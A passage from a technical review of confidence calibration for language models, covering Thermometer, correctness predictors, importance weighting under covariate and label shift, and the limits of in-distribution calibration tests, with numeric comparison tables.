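Shrinking can increase the error of an unusual group's estimate. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) derives the exact condition under which this happens, which depends on how far the group's true value lies from the center. In the example, with the sampling variance kept at 0.40, shrinking helps if the group's true accuracy is between about 61% and 91%. If the true accuracy is 50%, shrinking raises the expected squared error in log-odds from 0.40 to 0.79. Averaged over groups that vary as assumed, shrinking lowers that error from 0.40 to 0.15.

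The between-group variance also has to be estimated. Even if we know each task's departure exactly, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 70% with five old tasks and 19% with 57.

Manggala and colleagues tested their method on MMLU with two models, Mistral and Gemma, and two prompts for eliciting a stated confidence. After fitting the regression, they bin its outputs within each group, as in scaling-binning. The table shows averages over the four model-prompt combinations. The error is like ECE but calculated within groups.

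| Calibrator | Error within groups |
|---|---|
| None | 0.603 |
| Platt scaling, one curve | 0.234 |
| Histogram binning in each group | 0.199 |
| One curve, then binning in each group | 0.166 |
| Hierarchical curves, then binning in each group | 0.161 |

Partial pooling itself contributed little, since the last two rows differ by only 0.005. The single curve does not use the labels to estimate how groups differ, so something else must explain its advantage over Platt scaling. One possible explanation is that measured error tends to be lower when outputs are rounded to a few values. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against fitting each group separately than for hierarchical curves.

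### Thermometer

If the new task has no labels at all, a network can try to predict the temperature from the questions. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the language model on each question and take its final feature vector, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token.
2. Feed that vector to a small network, which outputs one positive number, a temperature for that question.
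3. Average these numbers over the task's questions.
4. Divide the model's logits by the average for every question in the task.

Training uses many labeled tasks. If T is the average temperature for a task, the network's weights are chosen to maximize the sum over tasks of

ln P(the task's right answers, given T) + λ · ln prior(T).

The first term is the usual objective of temperature scaling, but T cannot be set freely for each task because a network shared by all tasks predicts it from the questions. The network can raise the objective only by learning which kinds of questions go with overconfidence. The prior is a gamma distribution that peaks at T = 1, where the model's probabilities stay unchanged. It is very broad, and λ is only 0.01, so it has little effect on ordinary temperatures. Shen and colleagues still needed it because training was numerically unstable without it.

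The researchers tested Thermometer on tasks left out of training. For MMLU and BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, they held out one task at a time. For MRQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions with free-text answers, they trained on six datasets and tested on six others. The table gives average ECE.

| Held-out tasks and model | Uncalibrated | One pooled temperature | Thermometer | Temperature from the task's own labels |
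|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects, Llama 2 7B | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| 57 MMLU subjects, FLAN-T5-XL | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| 23 BIG-bench tasks, Llama 2 7B | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| 23 BIG-bench tasks, FLAN-T5-XL | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| 6 MRQA datasets, Llama 2 7B | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |

The pooled temperature accounts for most of the improvement in every row, though only a little over 60% in the fourth. In the third row, the network adds no further improvement. The first row is Thermometer's best case on Llama 2, but its Brier score there was only slightly better than the pooled temperature's (0.162 against 0.166). The MRQA grader was also very lenient, accepting any answer that shared at least one word with the reference.

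On MMLU, Thermometer had a lower ECE than a temperature fitted to the task's own labels when the task had fewer than about thirty labels. The prior in the worked example was worth a similar number of labels. Thermometer also needed very few unlabeled questions. Its ECE was 0.081 with a single question, 0.074 when averaging over 16, and 0.078 when averaging over 128. This suggests that the network mainly identifies the subject, which is usually clear from one question.

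### A curve from twenty unlabeled questions

Li and colleagues predict a precision curve instead of a temperature. The curve gives the accuracy of all answers above each confidence threshold. They build thousands of artificial tasks, called slices, from datasets already divided into domains, and compute each slice's curve. Each slice mixes a random number of domains in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B takes twenty unlabeled questions from a slice and predicts its curve at ten thresholds.

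We can turn the predicted curve into a calibrator by counting the answers above each threshold, which takes no labels. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence above 0.8, with a predicted precision of 85%, and 40 of them have a confidence above 0.9, with a predicted precision of 90%. The first group then contains 51 correct answers and the second 36. That leaves 15 correct answers among the 20 between the thresholds, an accuracy of 75%. The subtraction magnifies errors in the predicted precision. If the network predicts 82% instead of 85% at the lower threshold, the estimated accuracy between the thresholds falls from 75% to 66%.

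The training loss penalizes overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates. This suits someone who wants a threshold above which at least 90% of answers are right. On MMLU slices with PaLM 2, the chosen threshold met that target 85% of the time, compared with 68% for a loss that penalizes both errors equally. The unequal penalty is a drawback for a calibrator, because the predicted curve tends to underestimate precision.

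The table gives the average ECE over the test slices.

| Dataset and model | Uncalibrated | One temperature for all domains | Temperature from 20 labeled answers | Curve from 20 unlabeled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-65B | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| MMLU, PaLM 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| XNLI, PaLM 2 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.045 |

Li and colleagues found that a calibrator using a prior and twenty unlabeled questions did better than one using labels for the same questions but no prior. The labeled baseline was weaker than it had to be, because they chose its temperature by minimizing ECE, which is mostly noise with only twenty answers. Fitting the temperature by log-likelihood would have been a fairer test.

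### From temperatures to correctness predictors

Both of those methods date from 2024, and their main results are for multiple-choice questions, using models that are now far out of date. Newer work mostly trains a network to predict whether an answer is correct. Such a predictor can change the ranking of answers, whereas a single temperature for a whole task can change it only slightly.

The predictor in *Generalized Correctness Models* is a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on graded answers from eight models. It transferred well to models it had not seen, with an ECE of 0.017 on Phi-3-mini and 0.029 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.026 and 0.022 for predictors trained on those models' own answers. Its calibration transferred less well to a new dataset. When trained on MMLU, the predictor ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 against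 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA labels, about 700 answers, lowered its ECE to 0.031.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that ranking also transfers better than calibration when the model changes instead of the dataset. They trained a predictor on 32,419 answers by seven recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It reads the question, the answer and any images, plus optional tags that name the benchmark and the model, so it works for models that don't provide token probabilities. Its mean AUROC was 0.814 on thirteen unseen models, against 0.862 on the models it was trained on. But its ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30 on four of the unseen models, all of them open. Recalibrating its scores with 100 labeled answers per model lowered their average ECE from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression.

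The order of the answers thus carries over better than the level of confidence. This helps when labels are scarce, because a small number can correct the level, while even a hundred would not have been enough to train a new predictor to rank answers this well.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) presents CalibFormer, a network with 0.61 million parameters that learns how to use a new task's labels for calibration. A language model classifies inputs with a few labeled examples in its prompt. It predicts each example's class before the label appears, so the prompt also serves as a small calibration set. CalibFormer takes the model's probabilities and its record of right and wrong predictions so far, and outputs the probability that the next prediction is correct.

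Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three models and ten tasks and tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. With randomly chosen labelled examples, it reduced average ECE from 10–26 points, depending on the model, to 4.5–7.2. A temperature fitted to the same examples reached 6.7–9.1, so most of the improvement came from the new labels, and training on other tasks added about two points. That training can also make calibration worse. On a set of Amazon reviews where Qwen3.5-9B was already well calibrated, CalibFormer raised its ECE from 4.9 to 5.4 points.

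Two variants of CalibFormer are relevant to Thermometer's design. Giving the network embeddings of the inputs raised average ECE from 5.4 to 8.5 points, apparently because it memorized the topics of the training tasks. Having it predict a temperature instead of a probability of correctness raised ECE to 7.5. Thermometer relies on the topic of the questions because it has no labels from the new task. Once a few labels are available, the model's accuracy on those examples seems to be a better guide than the topic.

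### How new the new tasks were

All of this rests on new tasks resembling old ones, so the results depend on how different the held-out tasks were.

| Source | Learned from | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 56 MMLU subjects | The remaining subject |
| Li and colleagues, MMLU | Mixtures of 57 subjects | New mixtures of the same subjects |
| Li and colleagues, XNLI | 140 combinations of genre and language | 10 other combinations |
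| Dhar and colleagues | 10 classification tasks | 8 other classification tasks |
| *Generalized Correctness Models* | MMLU | TriviaQA |
| Hayes and colleagues | 15 benchmarks | 5 other benchmarks |

The first three rows are mild tests of transfer to new tasks. A new MMLU subject has the same four-option format as the others and is often closely related to one of them, as high school physics is to college physics. Li and colleagues' mixtures of known subjects are not new tasks. Their XNLI test holds out whole domains, and there the threshold for 90% precision succeeded 74% of the time, about as often as on familiar domains (75%). But when the held-out domain was, for example, travel guides in one language, the training data may still have included travel guides in other languages.

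The number of training tasks also matters. Thermometer's ECE fell sharply when Shen and colleagues raised the number of MMLU training subjects from five to ten, then fell more slowly as they added subjects up to 56. CalibFormer lost only 0.4 points when Dhar and colleagues halved its training data.

The last row of the table may not be the strongest evidence, even though Hayes and colleagues' benchmarks range from olympiad mathematics to photographs taken by blind people. In four rounds that each left out five benchmarks, AUROC averaged 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the rest. But those figures pool several benchmarks, so a predictor scores higher if it can distinguish harder benchmarks from easier ones. In their main test, pooled AUROC was 0.863, but the average within single benchmarks was 0.793, and for GPQA it was 0.653. They also report no ECE for the excluded benchmarks,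 so the test doesn't show whether calibration carried over.

Calibrators transfer less well when the subject changes more. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that learned confidence predictors transferred well to unseen datasets within a domain, especially factual recall, but much worse from factual recall to mathematics. Even among factual questions, Srey and colleagues found that their calibrator transferred more reliably between TriviaQA and SciQ than to or from PopQA, which contains questions about obscure entities.

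How well a calibrator transfers to a new model depends on which models it was trained on. Temperatures that Thermometer predicted for Llama 2 7B also improved calibration for the 13B and 70B models in the same family. When Hayes and colleagues trained only on their four strongest models, mean AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding two more of the less capable models raised it to 0.814. Weaker models make different mistakes, and a predictor trained on few such mistakes does not detect them.

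Further training can also change a model, so a calibrator fitted at one stage may not suit another. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) applied a calibrator from one stage of a model's training to other stages, and the calibrator's ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. Transfer became less consistent for later versions of a model trained with RLCR, a method that rewards calibrated confidence.

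The format change that matters most in practice, from multiple choice to long free-text answers, is largely untested. Dhar and colleagues note that their method does not extend easily to open-ended answers, which have no fixed list of classes and often no clear definition of a correct prediction.

A team with graded answers from several tasks can test how well calibrators transfer between them. The team leaves out one task at a time, predicts that task's calibrator from the others, and compares the prediction with a calibrator fitted to the task's own labels. The variance of the differences, minus the part due to sampling noise, estimates the between-task variance that partial pooling needs. If the between-task variance is small, a pooled calibrator may be enough, but if it is large, even ten labels from a new task deserve considerable weight. The estimate holds only for new tasks that differ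 from the old ones about as much as the old ones differ from each other, so twenty multiple-choice exams give little idea of the error to expect on written legal advice.

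## Reweighting labeled answers to match an unlabeled new domain

A team's graded answers may all come from one domain, such as trivia, while it has only ungraded questions from its target domain, such as law. The team can use the ungraded questions to see which kinds of question are common in the target domain, then give more weight to graded answers to those kinds of question when it fits its calibrator.

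Reweighting works under **covariate shift**, where the mix of questions changes between domains but the model's chance of answering any given question correctly stays the same.

### The weighted loss

Let p_s(x) and p_t(x) be the frequencies of question x in the source and target domains. Let L(x) be the calibrator's expected loss on x, for example its expected squared error. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in both domains. Multiplying and dividing the target loss by p_s(x) gives

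Σ p_t(x)·L(x) = Σ p_s(x)·w(x)·L(x), with w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x).

The right side is an average over source questions, which have labels. Pampari and Ermon (2020) point out in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* that the identity holds for any calibrator fitted by minimizing a loss. The ratio w(x), called an importance weight, serves the same purpose as the weights that undo selective labeling.

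Nobody knows the two frequencies for real text, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The team trains it to tell target questions from source questions, which takes no correctness labels. If the classifier gives x a probability c(x) of coming from the target, then

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)) × (number of source questions / number of target questions).

### An example with two topics

Suppose a model's answers with a certain score are right 90% of the time on topic A and 60% on topic B. The source domain is 80% A and 20% B, and the target domain is the reverse. With equal numbers of questions from each domain, the classifier gives a topic A question a 0.2 probability of coming from the target domain and a topic B question 0.8, so their weights are 0.25 and 4.

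| | Topic A | Topic B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded source answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Weight | 0.25 | 4 | |
| Weighted answers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Weighted correct answers | 18 | 48 | 66 |

An unweighted calibrator gives 0.84. The weighted one gives 0.66, which is the true accuracy in the target domain.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because 20 of the 100 answers now carry 80% of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 100 to 31. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.088, about what 29 graded answers from the target domain would give.

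Now suppose the target's questions on topic B are harder, and the model gets only 40% of them right at this score. The true accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, but the weighted estimate is still 0.66. No other weights based on topic would reveal the error, because the topics' proportions haven't changed.

Describing the questions in finer detail might help. Suppose topic B consists of routine questions, with 70% accuracy, and hard ones, with 20%. If the routine share falls from 80% in the source to 40% in the target, accuracy on B falls from 60% to 40%. Weights of 0.25 for topic A, 2 for routine B and 12 for hard B recover the true accuracy of 0.50. But only four of the hundred graded answers are to hard B questions, and they carry 48% of the weight, so the effective sample size drops to 16.

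### Three premises

| Premise | If it fails | What unlabeled questions can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: the source contains every kind of question found in the target | No graded answers represent the missing kinds | A classifier separates the domains almost perfectly |
| Accurate weights | A few answers with wrongly large weights dominate the fit | The weights change when the classifier is retrained |
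| Unchanged accuracy on each kind of question | The fit approaches the wrong curve, however many labels it uses | Nothing |

The first and third premises are hard to satisfy together. If x is the full text of a question, accuracy on x can hardly change unless the right answer has changed over time, since the same model is answering the same question. But the two domains then share almost no questions, so there is no overlap. Describing questions only by topic restores the overlap but makes it much less certain that accuracy stays the same.

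Accuracy at a given confidence score can also change when the questions stay the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose a confidence threshold for Qwen3-4B on science questions from ARC Challenge, aiming for at most 10% errors among accepted answers. With the original prompt, 7.3% of accepted answers were wrong. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% were wrong at the same threshold. Reweighting the questions would not correct this change, because both prompts used the same questions and every weight would be 1.

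### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

Calibrating without target labels requires some assumption about accuracy in the target domain. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this with two imaginary target domains. In both, every question looks the same and every answer has the same score, but the model is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method without target labels receives identical data in both cases, so it must return the same confidence, which is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

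The two versions of topic B are a milder case. The true accuracy is 0.66 in one and 0.50 in the other, so any single estimate is off by at least 0.08 in one of them. The covariate shift assumption rules out the second version.

Labels can test the assumption, but they may be more useful for replacing the weighted estimate. It takes nearly 50 graded target answers on B with this score to have an 80% chance of detecting that accuracy on B is 40% instead of 60%, while as few as 29 graded target answers would make the weighted estimate unnecessary.

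Unknown weights cause a similar problem even if accuracy is unchanged. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider how to certify that a system answers at least a set share of target questions with at most a set error rate. They prove that if only an upper limit on the weights is known, no amount of labeled source data and unlabeled target data makes certification reliably possible. Their method assumes that the shift acts only through a fixed list of question groups. When they tried to certify a system for news questions using graded answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, the method issued no certificates.

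### Label shift

Label shift reverses the assumption. The share of correct answers changes, but correct answers have the same distribution of scores as before, and so do incorrect ones. The log-odds of being correct then move by the same amount at every score,

ln(target accuracy / (1 − target accuracy)) − ln(source accuracy / (1 − source accuracy)).

Selecting answers by outcome produces the same kind of constant shift. The target accuracy can be estimated from unlabeled scores. Suppose source accuracy is 70%, and 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones score above 0.9. If 45% of target answers score above 0.9, the target accuracy π satisfies 0.8π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.45, so π = 30%. The log-odds fall by 1.69, so a calibrated confidence of 0.84 becomes 0.49.

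Label shift is a natural assumption in medicine, where a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. It is less natural for correctness, because a model may make more confident mistakes in an unfamiliar domain. If 60% of incorrect answers in the target domain scored above 0.9, a model with 30% accuracy there would have 66% of its answers above 0.9. The equation would then give an accuracy of 72%.

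### Growing divergence and noisy weights in image classification

Work on weighted calibrators began with image classifiers. Pampari and Ermon took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and changed their proportions, so they knew the true weights. For one pair, the ratio was 1:4 in the source and 4:1 in the target. Ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.124 on the target, while weighted temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.030, close to the 0.027 from fitting to target labels.

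As the domains moved further apart, the unweighted calibrator fell further behind the one using true weights, which stayed about as good as a calibrator fitted on target labels. With very few calibration images, the weighted calibrator could do worse than the unweighted one. Adding enough noise to the weights made the result worse than no calibration.

Estimated weights gave mixed results. Pampari and Ermon tested 12 transfers between four styles of object picture, such as clip art and photographs. Weighting reduced ECE in 11 of them with Platt scaling, but in only six with temperature scaling. Their version of Platt scaling has many parameters, which may make it more sensitive to the distribution of the calibration data.

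Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found equally uneven results for digits. For a classifier trained on the handwritten digits in USPS and tested on those in MNIST, a larger set, weighting cut the ECE after temperature scaling from 36.9 to 7.7 points. For one trained on MNIST and tested on the house numbers in SVHN, weighting raised the ECE from 10.3 to 25.5 points, with a standard deviation of 9 points across ten runs on the same data. Also training features to make the two domains look alike brought the ECE down to 8.6 points, but the standard deviation was still 5.6. Most source images had weights close to zero, so the result depended on a few images whose weights changed from run to run.

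*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains why distance between domains matters by bounding the difference between source and target loss with an expression that grows with the variance of the weights. In the two-topic example, that variance is 2.25, and dividing 100 labels by 1 + 2.25 gives the effective sample size of 31. The paper's remedy is to collect graded data from several domains, divide it into clusters, and give each new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. This needs no target data in advance, and its ECE was 8.9 points lower than that of earlier methods that use unlabeled target data.

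*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't use weights. It corrupts labeled images to varying degrees, finds the version whose mean confidence is closest to the target's, and uses the temperature fitted to that version. The method assumes that equal mean confidence implies a similar relation between confidence and accuracy, but by the two-worlds argument this need not be true.

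Calibration still transfers poorly between image domains. In a 2026 comparison, *Expectation Consistency Loss* reports that a recent digit classifier calibrated on source data had an ECE of 1.5 points in the source domain and 16.2 in the target domain.

### Moving an acceptance threshold between question sets

Salem and colleagues also compared ways of using source and target data for language models. They chose thresholds rather than fitting probabilities, and required each threshold to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. The source was MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, and the target was ARC Challenge. The table shows the share of ARC questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

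| Data used | No target labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Weighted source | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Target only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Source and target pooled | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

Weighting helped somewhat, but using 100 target labels worked much better. With 25 labels, the target-only method could not accept any answers, because certifying a 10% error rate requires at least 29 accepted answers, even if all are correct.

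The comparison doesn't include error rates, so a higher share of accepted answers could reflect a laxer threshold. That probably did little harm here. Thresholds fitted to ARC itself accepted about 70% of answers with an average error rate of 6.7%, so accepting the most confident 38% should be safe. The shift was also from harder questions to easier ones. A threshold fitted to easier questions and applied to harder ones would be more likely to let through errors than to reject good answers.

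Other transfers failed. With source data only, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions. From Natural Questions to TriviaQA, no method answered any questions, even with 500 target labels. Salem and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two datasets, but that would not explain why the target-only method failed, since it uses no source data. A more likely cause is that the scores or the models' accuracy on TriviaQA were not good enough to achieve a 10% error rate.

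Results for thresholds do not carry over directly to calibrators. In another experiment, Salem and colleagues chose a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set that was half hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. But Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the confidence score, so accuracy at each score had not changed, and a calibrator with a flexible shape would have needed no correction.

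### Weighted Platt scaling for language model judges

Afrin and Shihab ran the closest test of weighted calibrators. They had eight small language models judge another model's answers in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries, and state the probability that each answer was correct. They fit each calibrator on 24 graded answers from one domain and tested it on 24 from another, for 448 transfers in all. The weights came from a classifier that compared the words in the questions.

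| Calibrator | Target labels | Mean Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | 0.393 | |
| Platt scaling, source | 0 | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, weighted source | 0 | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, corrected for label shift | 0 | 0.437 | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature, source | 0 | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature, seven other domains | 0 | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
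| Temperature, target | 16 | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |

Weighting changed nothing because the classifier separated the domains perfectly in the typical transfer. Every source question then looked equally unlike the target, so the weights were all tiny and similar, and rescaling them to average 1 made them nearly equal. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A value this high can mean that the weights corrected nothing, as it did here, so it should be read together with the classifier's accuracy.

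The sample was also too small for a fair test of overlap. With about 40 questions and many more distinct words, a classifier can separate almost any two groups on the data used to train it. A larger sample, or a coarser description of the questions, might reveal some overlap.

Afrin and Shihab confirmed in controlled simulations that the weighting code worked. When they simulated a relation between score and correctness that Platt scaling could not represent, and shifted the scores in opposite directions in the two domains, weighting cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, close to the 0.257 obtained with the true weights. When they instead reversed the relation between score and correctness, no method helped.

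Fitting to the 16 target labels gave the best Brier score in the table, but 0.243 is barely better than the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to every answer. Most of the gain probably came from moving extreme scores toward 0.5. If a judge's probabilities start out better, fitting to source data can make them worse. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Platt scaling raised the Brier score by 0.052 when fitted to source data and lowered it by 0.052 when fitted to 16 target labels.

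### Weights from embeddings

Embeddings can show overlap between domains that doesn't appear in individual words. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a domain classifier on embeddings of MMLU questions. They used weights from this classifier to build prediction sets, which are lists of options meant to include the right answer 90% of the time. Across 272 pairs of subjects, weighting raised the median share of sets containing the right answer for all 16 models tested, and made the sets somewhat larger.

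Part of this gain may come from caution rather than better weights. The method reserves some weight for the possibility that the new question is unlike any source question, and this reserve grows as the weights become more uneven. With an effective sample size of 31, the reserve would be between 3% and 15% of the total. If it exceeds 10%, the set includes every option. A calibrator must return one probability, so it lacks this safeguard.

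Overlap is most likely to hold when the target is a new mixture of domains that already have labels. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) sets up such a case, with a calibration set split evenly between TriviaQA and GSM8K and test sets that mix the two in random proportions.

If a confidence score no longer separates correct from incorrect answers in the new domain, even correct weights cannot fix that. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC near 0.5, about chance, for biomedical questions much harder than the source questions.

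### Predicting correctness instead of weighting

The same source labels can train a probe, a model that predicts whether an answer is correct from richer information than the confidence score. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) run such a probe on answers to unlabeled target questions, then fit isotonic regression from the confidence score to the probe's predictions. The fitted calibrator needs only the score.

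In the two-topic example, a probe that had learned the topics' accuracies would predict 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. Averaging these predictions over the target's questions gives 0.66, the same estimate as weighting. If accuracy on B fell to 0.4, the average would still be 0.66.

Dey and colleagues prove that, as with other pseudo-labels, only the probe's average error at each score matters. This is a weaker requirement than accurate weights for every question. A probe also avoids the very large weights that make estimates noisy. But it also returns predictions for kinds of questions that the source never contained, and no graded answers support those predictions. Dey and colleagues therefore use labeled target answers to decide whether to adopt the new calibrator.

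## What a test on the calibration set's own distribution shows

Dey and colleagues need labeled answers from the new domain because nothing else can confirm that a calibrator works there. Most published calibration figures come from an easier test, in which researchers split one dataset at random, fit the calibrator on one part and measure its error on the other. This gives a best-case figure, which is little evidence of how the calibrator will do on questions from other datasets.

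### Three kinds of test

Researchers can test a calibrator on the answers used to fit it, on held-out answers from the same dataset, or on answers from another dataset, model or period.

Testing a calibrator on the answers used to fit it can reveal bias but not variance, so a small error there is weak evidence that it will do well on other answers. In Khan and Misri's study, isotonic regression looked perfect on the answers used to fit it and did much worse on others.

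Held-out answers from the same dataset expose variance as well. They show whether the calibrator learned a relation between score and correctness that holds for new answers of the same kind. Whether that relation survives a change is a separate matter. For a calibrator g and a score s,

|g(s) − P_new(correct | s)| ≤ |g(s) − P_cal(correct | s)| + |P_cal(correct | s) − P_new(correct | s)|.

Here P_cal is the calibration set's distribution, and P_new is the distribution of answers the calibrator will be used on. A held-out test measures the first term on the right, which is the only term that more labels shrink. Splitting one benchmark randomly in half makes the second term zero by design, because both halves have the same mix of questions, model, prompt and grader.

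*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) provides an example of how a change in the mix of answers can matter. On held-out computer-security questions, Qwen3-8B's answers with a calibrated confidence of 70% to 80% had a mean confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But accuracy was 50% when the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, and 91% when it had not. Answers that followed such weighing made up about 39% of the group. If that share doubled, accuracy would fall to 59% while mean confidence stayed at 76%. The calibrator passes a test on a random half of the same benchmark because the share there is nearly the same.

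Zollo and colleagues average their main results over ten random splits of each dataset, which reduces sampling noise but still tests the calibrator on the distribution it was fitted to. One dataset, PolyMath, has mathematics problems in eight languages, and a random split will normally put all eight in both the calibration and test sets. Zollo and colleagues test language and domain shift separately, and they list robustness among the benefits of learning a new score from agreement. A team can also refit their method to a new domain without labels, but the gap between agreement and accuracy may differ there, and detecting a difference requires labels.

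### Low calibration error with little to act on

A confidence score can be well calibrated on the calibration set's own distribution and still be almost useless. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) fitted isotonic regression to the stated confidence of five models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on 1,000 others, with GPT-4o as the grader. ECE fell from 61–89 points to 1.5–6, but the Behavioral Alignment Score, a decision score, rose only to about zero.

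The decision score is in effect Feng and colleagues' net benefit per answer (a gain of 1 for accepting a right answer, a loss of t / (1 − t) for accepting a wrong one), averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence s therefore contributes

- s if it is correct,
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected contribution to the score is s + (1 − p)·ln(1 − s), which is highest when the confidence s equals p. Overconfidence lowers it more than underconfidence does. When p = 0.5, the expected contribution is 0.15 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.05 at 0.1, and −0.25 at 0.9.

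The table gives their results. The last column, which is not from the study, applies the formula to a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE in points: before, after | Decision score: before, after | Decision score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 88.6, 3.6 | −3.86, 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 64.2, 6.0 | −0.66, 0.000 | 0.008 |
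| Grok-3-Mini | 19.6% | 60.7, 1.7 | −0.88, 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.4% | 68.1, 1.5 | −2.97, 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1, 1.8 | −3.63, 0.004 | 0.004 |

(The accuracies come from the study's main benchmark. The first two models had a higher uncalibrated ECE in the calibration experiment, so their accuracy there was probably lower, which would bring the constant's score down to about 0.001 or 0.002.)

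A system that never answers also scores zero, so the calibrators did about as well as abstaining on every question, or as the constant predictor. Most of the rise from −3.86 came from no longer assigning full certainty to wrong answers. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so a wrong answer stated with full certainty contributes −8.2, a penalty that any low constant confidence avoids.

If every answer has a confidence of 0.2 and 20% are correct, only users with thresholds below 0.2 act. Their gain falls from 0.2 at a threshold of zero to nothing at 0.2, and the average over all thresholds is about 0.02. A score that perfectly separated right from wrong answers would give an average gain of 0.2. Calibration cannot close that gap, because stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones here. In the main benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's error rate was 0.91 over all its answers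 and 0.89 over accepted answers, averaged across all possible confidence cutoffs.

High decision scores need the same comparison with a constant confidence. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o was right 91.3% of the time and its uncalibrated confidence scored 0.70. A constant confidence of 0.913 would also have scored 0.70.

The SimpleQA calibrators are accurate because they have learned how rarely the models are right on SimpleQA. Llama-3.3-70B answered 84% of MedQA questions correctly, so if its SimpleQA calibrator returned about 0.19 there too, that confidence would be 65 points too low.

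### Moving a calibrator between datasets and models

Ma and colleagues measured such errors by fitting calibrators to the average probability of the answer's tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, then applying them unchanged to another dataset or to the other model.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Accuracy: fitted, tested | ECE, uncalibrated | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
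| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 82%, 35% | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 35%, 82% | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 94%, 70% | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 70%, 94% | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 82%, 94% | 0.062 | about 0.06 | about 0.06 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 94%, 82% | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
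| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 35%, 70% | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 70%, 35% | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

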